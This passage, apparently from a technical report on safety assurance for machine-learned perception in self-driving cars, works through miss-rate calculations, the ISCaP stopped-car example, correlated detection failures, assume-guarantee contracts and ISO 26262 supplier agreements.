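Both figures are for independent images, but the 12 images from one approach all show the same sign. In the worst case, the developers would need 26,393 separate approaches. With that many, they could test the original limit directly, since about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign would show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 2 in 10,000. At the 99.9% confidence Pai uses for the image test, the direct test would take about 34,500 approaches.

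One of Pai's other requirements does cover whole approaches. The detector may miss at most 18.7% of the images in a set of 12, which allows two misses but not three. Pai gets this figure by adding one standard deviation to the average. If the requirement applies to every approach, it is too strict, because a detector that misses images independently at exactly the permitted 10% rate would violate it in about 11% of approaches.

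### Hazardous misperception patterns

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) presents a more general method, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), developed at the University of Waterloo with the car-parts maker DENSO. ISCaP is a template for the part of an assurance case that connects a limit on crashes to a detector's test results.

Its central concept, the hazardous misperception pattern, consists of a driving scenario in which some behaviour by the car would cause a crash, and all the sequences of perception errors that would make the car behave that way in that scenario. For example, if the car is waiting to turn left while another car approaches, the dangerous sequences are those in which the detector misses or misplaces the approaching car for long enough that the waiting car turns in front of it.

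The probability of a crash from one pattern is then a product of three factors:

P(crash) = P(crash | scenario and errors) × P(errors | scenario) × P(scenario)

The vertical bar means "given". Salay and colleagues call the three factors the crash rate, the misperception rate and the exposure. The total for the detector is the sum of the products for all the patterns, plus a residual for crashes that no pattern covers. They suggest that the residual could be based on a US list of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported crashes of light vehicles, leaving 0.6%. Using that figure assumes that self-driving cars crash in the same situations as people do, which seems doubtful for crashes caused by a detector.

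Each pattern also needs an argument that it is complete, meaning that no other sequence of detector errors could cause a crash in this scenario. If a sequence is missing from the pattern, the calculation leaves out its risk.

### The stopped car

Salay and colleagues work through one pattern, in which a self-driving car with a top speed of 40 km/h approaches a stopped car in a small city. A lidar detector checks for objects ten times a second, and a tracker keeps each object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row.

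According to physics and simulation, the worst time for the car to stop braking is when it is 19.65 metres from the stopped car. If it instead accelerates for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, even emergency braking can no longer prevent a crash. Adding the nine missed frames that the tracker can bridge gives 14 misses. Stopping from top speed takes 55 frames, so the dangerous pattern is at least 14 misses in up to 55 frames.

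They then measured how often the detector misses a car directly ahead, separately for crowded scenes (more than ten objects within 40 metres) and all others. To allow for sampling error, they used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
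| At least 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.115 in 10,000 | 20.6 in 10,000 |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

The fourth row uses the same binomial formula as for the no-entry sign. Weighting that row by the last row gives a misperception rate of 1 in 10,000 for each stopped car. The crash rate is 1, because Salay and colleagues assume that every such pattern ends in a crash. They base the exposure on one stopped car every 500 metres. At top speed the car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so about 0.22% of frames end an approach to a stopped car. Multiplying the three factors gives 2.2 in 10 million per frame.

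At ten frames a second, an hour has 36,000 frames, so this bound is about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one every 125 hours. As a check, a car at 40 km/h meets 80 stopped cars an hour at this spacing, and 80 times 1 in 10,000 is also 0.008. Salay and colleagues set no target, but no carmaker could accept this crash rate for one pattern alone.

This figure is an upper bound, though, and most of it comes from having too little data. Crowded scenes contribute 89% of it, even though the detector missed a smaller share of cars in them than in ordinary scenes. Their bound is high only because the test included just 67 crowded frames, with three misses. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same share of misses, the bound for the whole pattern would fall to about 0.0009 per hour. Collecting more crowded frames would therefore be a cheap way to lower the bound without changing the detector.

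Sixty-seven frames are also too few for the normal approximation that Salay and colleagues use, which works poorly with only three misses. An exact calculation puts the upper end of the interval at about 15% instead of 11%, which raises the bound for the pattern sixteenfold, to about 0.13 crashes per hour. The misperception rate is very sensitive to the miss rate per frame because each misperception requires at least 14 misses.

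*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) reused the stopped-car case with a camera detector, but left out the step from frames to sequences. It multiplied a miss rate of 23% per frame by the exposure, which gave 5.1 in 10,000 per frame. Because this calculation treats a single missed frame as a crash, the result is about 18 crashes per hour. Including the missing step would not have helped, because at a miss rate of 23% the binomial formula gives at least 14 misses in 55 frames for about 40% of stopped cars.

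### When misses come together

Pai's derivation and the stopped-car example both assume that the detector's misses are independent from frame to frame. As in York's lane-centring case, this is rarely true, because the cause of a miss usually lasts for many frames.

The table shows how the number of dangerous failures per 10,000 signs or stopped cars changes under three assumptions. It uses the permitted 10% for the sign detector and the upper bounds for the lidar detector.

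| Assumption | Missed signs (limit: 2) | Dangerous misses of a stopped car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misses are independent | 0.5 | 1 |
| The same, but the detector misses one object in 1,000 in every frame | 10.5 | 11 |
| The detector misses each object in all frames or none | 1,000 | about 700 |

In the last row, the system misses 10% of signs, 500 times the limit, even though the detector meets its requirement of 10% per image.

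Much weaker dependence would also break the limit. If the miss rate varies from sign to sign just enough that the correlation between two misses of the same sign is 0.1, the system would miss about 81 signs in 10,000, forty times the limit. This figure comes from the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of such variation.

Pai's proposed image test would be unlikely to reveal this. If the detector missed 2 of every 10,000 signs in every image of them, these signs alone would use up the whole limit. But they would raise the average miss rate by only 0.02 percentage points, and the test allows an error of 1.2 points.

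Assuming independence also makes the calculation for the stopped car focus on the wrong sequences of misses. The tracker drops a car only after nine consecutive misses, so 14 scattered misses are harmless. If misses were independent at 6.7% per frame, a run of nine would happen at about one stopped car in a billion. Nearly all the real danger must therefore come from long runs with a shared cause, which the formula leaves out. Salay and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that independence suits typical cars, but that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. ISCaP allows a different formula for each condition, so an engineer could treat unusual cars separately, but the example doesn't do so.

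Simulation also suggests that long runs of missed detections matter most. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gave a simulated car different patterns of perception error while it followed another vehicle. Detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the longest gap between detections had a much larger effect.

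### Does Pai's reply hold?

Pai accepts that successive images are not independent, but says he assumes independence only to set the requirements and that verification must use realistic, correlated sequences of images. He adds that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, and concludes that requirements derived from random errors are the minimum needed.

The reply works if someone actually uses continuous recordings to test the top requirement, that the system misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000. A detector that persistently missed certain signs would then fail. But in that case the evidence for safety comes from testing whole approaches, and the 10% figure is only a design target.

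The reply fails if the 10% figure has to guarantee safety by itself. Pai says that the requirements meet the safety limit "by construction", but this is true only when misses are independent. The derivation relies on independence as what Jackson and Zave call an assumption about the world, and here that assumption is false. The argument about random errors doesn't fix this, because consistent failure is worse than random failure and a requirement based on random errors cannot protect against it.

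The 10% figure is not strictly necessary either. A detector that missed every second image would have a 50% miss rate but would still supply six detections in every 12 images, so the system would confirm every sign.

As with lane keeping, a limit on average errors is therefore not enough. A manufacturer that buys the detector from another firm should also limit the share of approaches with seven or more misses, and the supplier would check that share on continuous recordings before delivery.

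### Why ordinary scores mislead

Average precision, the usual score for object detectors, does not depend on the order of the frames in a drive, so it cannot show whether misses occur in consecutive frames.

It also gives most objects equal weight. In a scenario from *EPSM* (2025), a self-driving car approaches a junction and fails to detect one vehicle coming from the left, which leads to a collision. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the car detects nearly everything else. A safety score that accounts for the distance to the missed vehicle falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames.

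Errors of the same size can also differ in importance. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) criticises the standard measures of overlap and distance for treating many kinds of error alike. For instance, placing a car one metre too far away is more dangerous than placing it one metre too close, because the planner will brake later. The paper proposes a measure based on simple geometric conditions and checks it against collision rates in simulation.

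ISCaP replaces general scores with what Salay and colleagues call risk-aware performance metrics. Each metric is the share of frames from a particular scenario and condition that contain a particular dangerous error. In the stopped-car example, the metric counts misses of the car directly ahead and ignores every other object, so the figure can be traced back to a specific kind of crash. *CODEI* (2025), on choosing sensors and software for robots, reports results in a similarly useful form, with separate miss and false-alarm rates for each class of object and environment, each with a confidence interval.

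Training can also target such errors. Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one detector in a driving simulator to match the correct boxes, and another to avoid errors that made the car break driving rules, for example by braking unnecessarily or colliding. The rule-trained detector had an accuracy of 0.84 on objects that mattered for the rules, compared with 0.54 for the other, but it was less accurate on the remaining objects, at 0.58 compared with 0.66. The car's total score for rule violations was 76 with the rule-trained detector and 106 with the other. In fog, the scores were 129 and 479.

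A buyer who looked only at the objects outside the rules would have chosen the more dangerous detector. But a metric that ignores irrelevant errors is only as good as the analysis that decides which objects matter. Fan and colleagues' rules covered only objects ahead in the car's own lane, so a child on the pavement would not count until she stepped into the road.

These scores may not reveal dependence. To check for it, a developer can report the longest run of misses for each object, as *Following the Flow* (2026) does for a detector of small moving objects. The paper divides the run by the time the object was present, which makes detectors easier to compare. For a safety requirement, the run should be in frames or seconds, because the tracker's memory and the braking distance determine how long a run is acceptable.

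### What splitting the claim gains

Despite these problems, splitting the claim into parts is often the only option. Suppose a carmaker wants to show directly, with 95% confidence, that its car has at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. It would need about 300 million hours of driving without such a failure. A thousand cars driving day and night would take 34 years, and a significant change to the software could mean starting again.

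Splitting the claim replaces one rate that is impractical to measure with several that can be measured. In the stopped-car example, 1,479 ordinary frames were enough for a bound of about 1 dangerous pattern in 87,000 stopped cars. Showing this directly would take about 260,000 approaches with no dangerous pattern. The information can also come from different sources, and Salay and colleagues suggest weather bureaus for the frequency of rain and sales statistics for the colours and shapes of cars. After retraining the detector, the developers have to repeat only the single-frame tests, on the same test sets, because the other figures don't depend on the detector.

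Splitting also shows which figure needs more work. Salay and colleagues set the crash rate to 1, but other parts of the car may still prevent a crash after a perception failure. In some of its experiments, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance that the driving software then fails. In the stopped-car example, that value would reduce the bound from 0.008 to 0.000008 crashes per hour. A carmaker would need evidence for this assumption, perhaps from adding long runs of misses to a simulated drive.

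Most of the saving in test data comes from assuming independence, just as it does for redundant channels. A wrong assumption matters more when the limit is stricter. A limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 is loose enough to check on whole approaches, so testing would reveal a wrong assumption. For a limit of one failure in 100 million hours, a car that meets 80 stopped cars an hour could fail at only one in 8 billion of them. Checking this on whole approaches would take about 24 billion stopped cars without a failure. No test of a single detector could rule out a rare kind of car that the detector always misses, so the manufacturer needs something else that would stop the vehicle in time, such as a different type of sensor, and evidence that it does not miss the same cars.

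## Contracts: what each part assumes and guarantees

A supplier can promise a miss rate only for stated conditions, and the manufacturer can rely on that promise only if its car provides those conditions. A safety contract records the conditions and the promise as a pair (*A*, *G*), where *A* is what a part assumes about its surroundings and *G* is what it guarantees if those assumptions hold.

Timing gives a simple example, with invented figures. A camera's supplier guarantees to deliver each picture within 50 milliseconds of taking it. The detector's supplier guarantees a list of objects within 100 milliseconds of receiving a picture. The planner's developers assume that the list is never more than 120 milliseconds out of date. All three parts can meet their contracts while the list is 150 milliseconds old, 30 more than the planner's developers assumed. At 108 km/h, the car travels another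 0.9 metres in those 30 milliseconds. Each supplier could miss the problem when testing its own part, because it appears only when the two delays are added together.

The theory of contracts arose from problems with combining parts built by different companies. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) describes how aircraft and car makers, which had designed most of their products in-house, began in the 1980s to buy entire subsystems from suppliers. Errors then came to light late, when the manufacturer put the subsystems together, and caused delays and extra cost. Contracts are meant to settle who is responsible for what before anyone builds the parts. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) explains that a company can then build one part itself and order the other. If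 the two contracts together imply the requirement on the whole, the company knows in advance that parts built to those contracts will meet it.

### When a part satisfies its contract

The theory treats a part *M* as the set of all its possible runs, where a run is a complete history of the part's inputs and outputs. *A* and *G* are sets of runs too. The part satisfies the contract if

*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*

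A contract requires a part's guarantee to hold whenever its assumption holds. It places no limit on the part's behavior when the assumption fails. For example, if the detector's supplier assumes at most 20 pictures a second and the camera sends 30, the detector can take a full second to answer and still satisfy its contract.

A supplier can therefore make a contract easier to satisfy by assuming more. If it assumes so much that no surroundings could meet the assumption, every part satisfies the contract, including one that does nothing. In *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017) call a contract "compatible" if some surroundings could meet its assumption and "consistent" if some part could satisfy it. Both conditions are easy to meet. For example, a contract that assumes every pedestrian wears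 a reflective vest is compatible, because such a road could exist.

### Replacing and combining parts

One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. In symbols, (*A*, *G*) refines (*A*′, *G*′) if

*A* ⊇ *A*′ and *G* ⊆ *G*′

The larger set *A* is the weaker assumption because it admits more situations. The rule applies once *G* has been extended to include every run in which *A* fails, which does not change which parts satisfy the contract. Any part that satisfies the refined contract also satisfies the original, so the manufacturer can swap it in without rechecking the other parts. For example, a detector that works by day and night and responds within 80 milliseconds can replace one that works only by day and responds within 100. A detector that responds within 60 milliseconds but needs sharper pictures cannot replace the original, because the camera may not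 supply them.

Composition gives the contract for two connected parts:

*G* = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂

*A* = (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂)

The symbol ¬ means all runs outside the set. The pair guarantees everything that either part guarantees. Its surroundings must meet both parts' assumptions, except where one part's guarantee already meets the other's assumption. The second term expresses this exception. For example, if the detector's supplier assumes pictures at most 50 milliseconds old, the camera's guarantee covers this, so the rest of the car does not have to. Benveniste and colleagues prove that if each part satisfies its own contract, the connected parts satisfy the composed one.

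In the timing example, let *x* be the camera's delay and *y* the detector's. The guarantees *x* ≤ 50 and *y* ≤ 100 imply only that *x* + *y* ≤ 150. The planner's assumption, *x* + *y* ≤ 120, does not follow, so it remains in the composed contract as something the surroundings must ensure, even though nothing outside these parts controls either delay. A leftover assumption like this shows an engineer that nobody has taken responsibility for it. The method works only if the planner's developers wrote down the limit of 120.

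A further operation, the quotient, gives the contract for a missing part. If the whole must satisfy (*A*, *G*) and the existing part satisfies (*A*′, *G*′), the missing part's contract is

(*A* ∩ *G*′, (*G* ∩ *A*′) ∪ ¬(*A* ∩ *G*′))

Suppose the camera takes *x* milliseconds, the detector takes *y*, and the limits are 50 for the camera and 120 for the total. The quotient is then a contract under which the detector may assume *x* ≤ 50 and must ensure *x* + *y* ≤ 120. A detector that always answers within 70 milliseconds satisfies it, and so does one that takes 90 when the picture arrives after 30. The quotient is the loosest contract that is still sufficient, though a flat limit of 70 would be easier to test.

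### Why probabilities do not simply multiply

A detector's supplier cannot guarantee that every answer is correct, so the guarantee has to include a probability. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) attaches input probabilities to the contract. The manufacturer in effect asks whether the supplier can build a part that behaves correctly in, say, 90% of runs if the inputs follow a given distribution.

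A detector's overall detection rate depends on the mix of conditions, as with the sign detector that did worse in snow. A detector that finds 99.8% of signs by day and 92% at night finds 99% overall if a tenth of the signs appear at night, and about 96% if half do. The assumption therefore needs to state what proportion of signs appear at night.

Delahaye and Caillaud also prove that if one part behaves correctly with probability *β*₁ and another with probability *β*₂, both do so with probability at least *β*₁ × *β*₂. This holds only if the parts have separate random inputs and neither controls a random input of the other. The rule therefore doesn't apply to two detectors looking at the same road, because they share the daylight, or to a camera and a detector, because the camera's output is the detector's input.

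Ignoring the condition can lead to a large underestimate of how often redundant parts fail together. The table gives the number of signs per 10,000 that two detectors with the same day and night figures would both miss, assuming that their misses are independent by day and independent at night.

| Share of signs at night | Each detector finds | Both miss, from multiplying the overall rates | Both miss, actual |
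| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.8% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 99.0% | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 95.9% | 17 | 32 |
| All | 92.0% | 64 | 64 |

Multiplying the two detectors' miss rates gives the correct joint miss rate only when all the signs appear in the same light. If a tenth of the signs appear at night, multiplying underestimates joint misses almost sevenfold, because darkness makes both detectors worse.

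When one part controls another's random input, Delahaye and Caillaud stop treating that input as random, so the guarantee has to hold whatever its value. If daylight were treated this way, the contract could guarantee only the night figure of 92%, which is safe but ignores the higher day figure. It is better to state the two figures separately and let the manufacturer weight them by its own mix of day and night use.

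*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations and gives each one its own guarantee. For example, combining rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night gives eight situations. The overall figure weights the guarantees by how often each situation occurs, and both the guarantees and the frequencies can change as data arrive from cars in use. If the car's estimated probability of rain is 70%, an observation counts as 0.7 of an observation for rain and 0.3 for dry weather.

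Each guarantee also has an uncertainty, which for a yes-or-no outcome is usually 2/(*n* + 2) after *n* observations. The uncertainty is 0.002 for a situation with 998 observations and 0.2 for one with eight, so a buyer can see where evidence is lacking. When Herd and colleagues tested the method on a detector of people and vehicles, they found weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall figure hid. The method assumes a roughly constant failure rate within each situation. They have so far applied it only to single parts, leaving composition to future work.

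Even the right mix may not be enough, as a study of TaxiNet suggests. TaxiNet is Boeing's experimental network for estimating an aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line of a taxiway. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that its heading estimates were 91.25% accurate in bright pictures and 53.87% in dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the line over two stretches of 20 steps each. It was 3% if both stretches were bright and 55% if both were dark. A model that pooled all the pictures gave 31%, which overstates the risk in bright conditions and understates it in dark ones.

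With one bright stretch and one dark stretch, the probability depended on which came first. For an aircraft that very probably started on the line and pointing along it, the probability was 32% if the bright stretch came first and 37% if the dark stretch did. When the starting condition required only that the aircraft probably be near the line, the figures were 37% and 57%. Presumably an aircraft that starts badly in the light has time to correct its position before dark. A contract for such a system should therefore state where the aircraft starts as well as how much of the time is dark.

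Watson and colleagues give a rule that doesn't require knowing the order of the stretches. Suppose that every type of stretch, from any start that meets a given condition, has an error probability of at most *ε* and leaves the aircraft meeting the same condition if no error occurs. Then *k* stretches in any order have an error probability of at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*k*. The drawback is that *ε* has to be large enough for the worst type of stretch.

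### "Inputs resemble the training data"

Using a contract requires someone to write down the assumptions, *A*. For a learned component, the most important assumption is usually that the inputs it receives in use resemble its training data, which is hard to express as a condition at an interface.

A meter can easily check an ordinary assumption, such as a supply voltage between 9 and 16 volts, at any moment. Resemblance to the training data is a property of a whole stream of pictures, so no single picture can violate it. Checking even a simple mix takes time, because a manufacturer would need records of about 100 trips to tell a 20% share of night trips from an assumed 10% with reasonable confidence. Resemblance also has to be defined by some measure, and two pictures that look alike to a person can differ in ways that affect the detector. The camera's supplier can hardly guarantee resemblance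 either, especially if the detector's supplier keeps its training data secret.

A vague assumption also weakens the guarantee. A part may do anything when its assumption fails, so a supplier could answer almost any complaint about a detector by arguing that the picture was unlike the training data. The argument would sound plausible because the detector's mistake would itself suggest that the picture was unfamiliar.

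Researchers often leave such assumptions out. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers that offer guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems. Only 8.5% of the labels they gave these assumptions concerned sensing or perception, while more than half concerned the mathematical model of the system. Assumptions about neural networks were rare and typically concerned properties set during training, such as how sharply the output can change with the input. The survey covers research papers, so industrial contracts may be better or worse.

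The usual response is to replace the assumption that inputs resemble the training images with a stated domain, such as dry motorways by day. The car can check much of this, and a runtime monitor can watch for some of the rest. But the stated domain is only a proxy for resemblance to the training images, so the detector may fail even when every listed condition holds. For example, a dry motorway by day can include low sun shining through a dirty windscreen, which the training images may not have covered.

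### Certificates with conditions

Another response is to prepare several guarantees and choose between them during use. *WAP* (2021), a paper on machine-readable safety information, describes conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts. Experts or an authorised body check the safety argument and issue the certificate in advance, as they would an ordinary one, but a ConSert has several variants, each with its own conditions. Some conditions are demands on other parts, and others are "runtime evidence", which can come from any check with a yes-or-no result. The product evaluates the conditions while it runs and uses whichever variant currently applies.

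The day-and-night detector could have one variant for 99.8% and another for 92%, and the planner could drive more slowly under the second. The manufacturer could then choose a safe speed without forecasting how many signs appear at night.

ConSerts are also intended for systems whose parts connect only during operation, such as the trucks in a convoy. With invented figures, one truck's certificate might allow automatic following at 10 metres if the truck ahead reports its braking within 100 milliseconds, at 40 metres if only the following truck's own radar is available, and not at all otherwise. The trucks would combine their certificates when they meet.

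The choice of variant can be wrong if the evidence for it is wrong. If a tenth of the signs appear at night and the light sensor wrongly reports daylight for one in ten of those, the detector misses about 2.9 signs per 1,000 in supposed daylight instead of 2. That error is small, and the manufacturer can include it in the failure budget. A condition that nobody thought of is harder to handle, because the certificate has no variant for it and no check that would reveal it. A check for resemblance to the training data could serve as runtime evidence, but someone would still have to show that the guarantee holds whenever an input passes the check.

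### Contracts for perception in a closed loop

Some researchers start from the controller and ask how wrong a detector can be before the controller fails. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use such "perception contracts". Let *x* be the true state of the car, *e* the environment and *h*(*x*, *e*) the detector's estimate. The contract gives a set *M*(*x*) of acceptable estimates for each state, and it has to meet two conditions for every state in a safe region *R* and every environment in a stated range:

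- Conformance: *h*(*x*, *e*) is in *M*(*x*), so the detector's estimate is always an acceptable one.
- Correctness: whichever estimate in *M*(*x*) the controller receives, its response keeps the car in *R*.

For example, if a car is 20 centimetres left of the lane's centre, *M*(*x*) might contain every estimate from 0 to 40 centimetres left. Correctness then means the steering copes with all of them. Engineers can prove this by analysing the controller and the car's motion, without looking inside the neural network. In existing work, they can only test whether the network conforms, because that depends on how it responds to real pictures. The approach gives the detector's supplier a precise target and a reason for every number in it, but showing that a learned component meets the target remains difficult.

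Such contracts can also help find the conditions that belong in the assumption. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) developed an algorithm that builds them from data and the safety requirement. They applied it to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. The analysis gives the conditions under which each can fly safely and can reveal others that may be dangerous, such as a low sun.

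During use, the car's true state is unknown, so the car cannot look up *M*(*x*). Miao and colleagues therefore apply the contract in reverse, inferring from the detector's estimate all the states that could have produced it. The controller then acts on the riskiest of these. They tested this in simulation, in different weather, on a cruise control that follows the car ahead and stays in its lane. Of 45 scenarios that were unsafe without the correction, 33 became safe, and the corrected drives took only 2.8% longer on average.

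Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 to cases where the inferred set of states did not fully conform, so the true state could lie outside it. They had learned the sets from data with another neural network, which means the correction relies on a second learned component.

Another weakness, according to Watson and colleagues, is that a contract cannot quantify the danger when a part does not meet it. A detector that conforms for 99.9% of pictures still fails the contract, and the manufacturer learns nothing about how safe the car is.

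A change of environment can also break conformance. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) try to measure this risk in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. For each true state, they use data to estimate a range for the probability of each possible state estimate, then compute the worst outcome that these ranges permit. When the system moves to a new environment, they collect new data and calculate how likely it is that the new probabilities still lie within the old ranges. The result is a guarantee, with confidence 1 − *γ*, that the system is safe with probability at least 1 − *β*. Wider ranges are more likely to contain the new probabilities, but they lower the guaranteed probability of safety.

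In a simulated task of steering to a target, the confidence was between 65% and 78% when the environment had not changed. It was zero in ten changed environments, where the success rate had fallen from 100% to 51% or less. The method therefore recognised large changes, but Peper and colleagues left out smaller ones because they could not determine whether these still fitted the model. A manufacturer would most need an answer in those cases. Their strictest guarantee uses the state with the lowest confidence, while the reported figures are medians, so up to half of the states could have lower confidence than reported.

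### Tools and modular assurance cases

Several programs can do the algebra. Older ones, such as OCRA and AGREE, mainly check whether one contract refines another. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) also computes compositions and quotients. It first supported contracts made of linear inequalities, which would be enough for the timing example. The paper applies the tool to autonomous systems, groups of cooperating machines, synthetic biology and digital circuits. Pacti rejects two parts that feed each other if each part's assumptions depend on what it receives. This could be a problem for a self-driving car, where the steering depends on the pictures and the pictures depend on where the car has steered.

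Other work extends what contracts can cover. Li, Nuzzo and colleagues added probabilities to the assumptions and guarantees, and used them to design controllers for an aircraft's electric power supply. *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (Mazo, Compton and colleagues, 2024) uses contracts to connect layers that run at different speeds, such as a route planner and a motor controller. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) covers requirements on the order of events.

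*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) includes a learned component directly. Its example is an emergency brake that uses the median reading of three distance sensors. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does so if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a trained model, has no guarantee. When the radar and laser are both within their error limit, the median is too, however wrong the camera is, because the median always lies between their two readings or equals one of them. A proof therefore covers driving behind a wide enough car without rain or snow, and all the testing can go into other conditions.

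Combining proof with testing can save a lot of testing. Suppose 3,000 simulated drives produce no failure. If they sample all conditions, we can be 95% confident that at most about one drive in 1,000 fails. If a proof covers 80% of drives and all 3,000 tests are in the remaining 20%, the same result lowers that limit to about one in 5,000 across all drives. These numbers are invented, but Vin and colleagues also got stronger guarantees this way than by testing the whole system with the same computing budget. The gain depends on the sensor makers' guarantees being true and on knowing how often their conditions hold. The tool produces an assurance case that records which evidence supports each claim, so a reviewer can see which claims rely on such assumptions.

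*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) organises the assurance case by contract. Each part has a module in which specialists argue that the part delivers its guarantee if its assumptions hold. Each connection also has a module, which contains the argument that one part's guarantee is enough for another's assumption. The paper's abstract example has eight modules, one for the system, three for its parts and four for the connections. McGeorge and Glomsrud work at DNV, a Norwegian assurance company whose recommended practice for AI-enabled systems also takes a modular approach.

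In the timing example, the modules for the camera and the detector would both succeed, but the module for the connection to the planner would fail because 150 milliseconds exceeds the 120-millisecond limit. A case that covered only the parts would contain no step that exposed this mismatch.

The contract determines what the specialists have to show about a part but doesn't help them show it. The detector's module still needs evidence that the detector works in the stated conditions and that those conditions include everything important. However, the modules limit the work when something changes. If the carmaker buys a detector that responds within 70 milliseconds, the camera's module can stay as it is, and only the detector's module and its connections need a new argument.

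## Agreements between manufacturer and supplier

A supplier's assumptions and guarantees protect people only once they are in documents that both firms can enforce. A supplier that develops a part before it has a customer publishes its assumptions, and the manufacturer checks them later. If the manufacturer commissioned the part, the two firms agree in advance who will do which safety work. European law adds further duties, though fewer for cars and aircraft than for medical devices.

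### Parts developed before the product is known

Suppliers of chips, motor controllers and software libraries usually want to sell the same part to several carmakers. They therefore develop it for assumed conditions of use, before anyone knows which product it will go into. ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context".

Such a supplier has no car to analyse for hazards. According to Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, the supplier assumes plausible hazards, safety goals and an integrity level, derives the part's requirements from them, and tests the part against those requirements. It publishes the assumptions in a safety manual, which also explains how to install and test the part. The supplier leaves any test that needs a complete vehicle to the manufacturer.

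Suppose, with invented figures, that the supplier of a lane detector assumes a camera 1.4 metres above the road. On a flat road, the detector can work out how far a painted line is to the side of the car:

sideways distance = camera height × (pixels from the centre ÷ pixels below the horizon)

If the camera's real height differs from the assumed height, every calculated distance is wrong by the same proportion. The supplier wants to guarantee positions to within 30 centimetres for lines up to 1.8 metres away, and it reserves 15 centimetres of that for the trained model's errors. Camera heights between 1.3 and 1.5 metres cause errors of at most 14 centimetres, so the supplier puts that height range in the safety manual.

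One carmaker mounts the camera at 1.35 metres in a hatchback, which is within the range and causes an error of 7 centimetres. The carmaker records the match and the drawing that shows the height, then moves on to the next assumption.

Another manufacturer mounts the camera at 2.1 metres in a delivery van. The detector estimates that a line is 1.2 metres away when it is 1.8 metres away, an error of 60 centimetres, and that a 3.6-metre lane is 2.4 metres wide. No part has failed, and the supplier's tests could not have revealed the problem because all the test pictures came from cars.

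Under the guidelines in ISO 26262, a manufacturer can resolve a mismatch by showing that the difference does not affect safety, changing the product, or having the part changed. An error of 60 centimetres is twice the guaranteed maximum, so the van's manufacturer cannot accept it. The manufacturer could mount the camera lower or ask the supplier for a version with an adjustable height setting.

The new setting might be enough for an ordinary program, but this model was trained on pictures taken at the height of a car's windscreen, and a road looks different from 70 centimetres higher. Somebody would also have to test the detector on pictures taken from a van, and perhaps retrain it.

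The integrity level can also be mismatched. If the supplier assumed level B and the van's hazard analysis gives level C, the manufacturer cannot rely on the detector alone. Under the standard's rules for splitting levels, the manufacturer could add a sufficiently independent level A part that can also meet the requirement. Intertek stresses that the level of a part developed out of context is only assumed, and becomes valid after the manufacturer has integrated the part.

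Intertek also says that most problems in integrating these parts come from violated assumptions rather than technical failures, and that manufacturers often neglect the safety manual. Intertek gives no figures and sells advice on the subject, but the claim is plausible. Schneider, Brandstaetter and colleagues (2012), some of whom worked at Audi and the chipmaker Infineon, had already found in *Safety Element out of Context* that requirements based on assumptions are inherently ambiguous, which makes it hard to determine who is responsible for what. If the lane detector's manual said only "camera at normal windscreen height", both the supplier and the van's maker could claim to have followed it.

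### The development interface agreement

When a manufacturer commissions a safety-related part, Part 8 of ISO 26262 requires the two firms to make a development interface agreement. It names a safety manager at each firm and specifies:

- which of the standard's development steps apply, and which firm carries out each one
- which documents and evidence the firms exchange, and who reviews them
- the target values for hardware failures that the part has to meet
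- the processes and tools that have to be compatible.

For the lane detector, the main entries might look like this:

| Activity | Who does it | What the other firm receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysing the car's hazards | Manufacturer | The requirements on the detector and its integrity level |
| Analysing how the detector can fail | Supplier | A list of failures and their effects at the detector's output |
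| Testing the detector alone | Supplier | Test results and the conditions they cover |
| Testing the detector in the car | Manufacturer | Any failures that the manufacturer traces to the detector |
| Investigating an accident | Both | Records that each firm holds |

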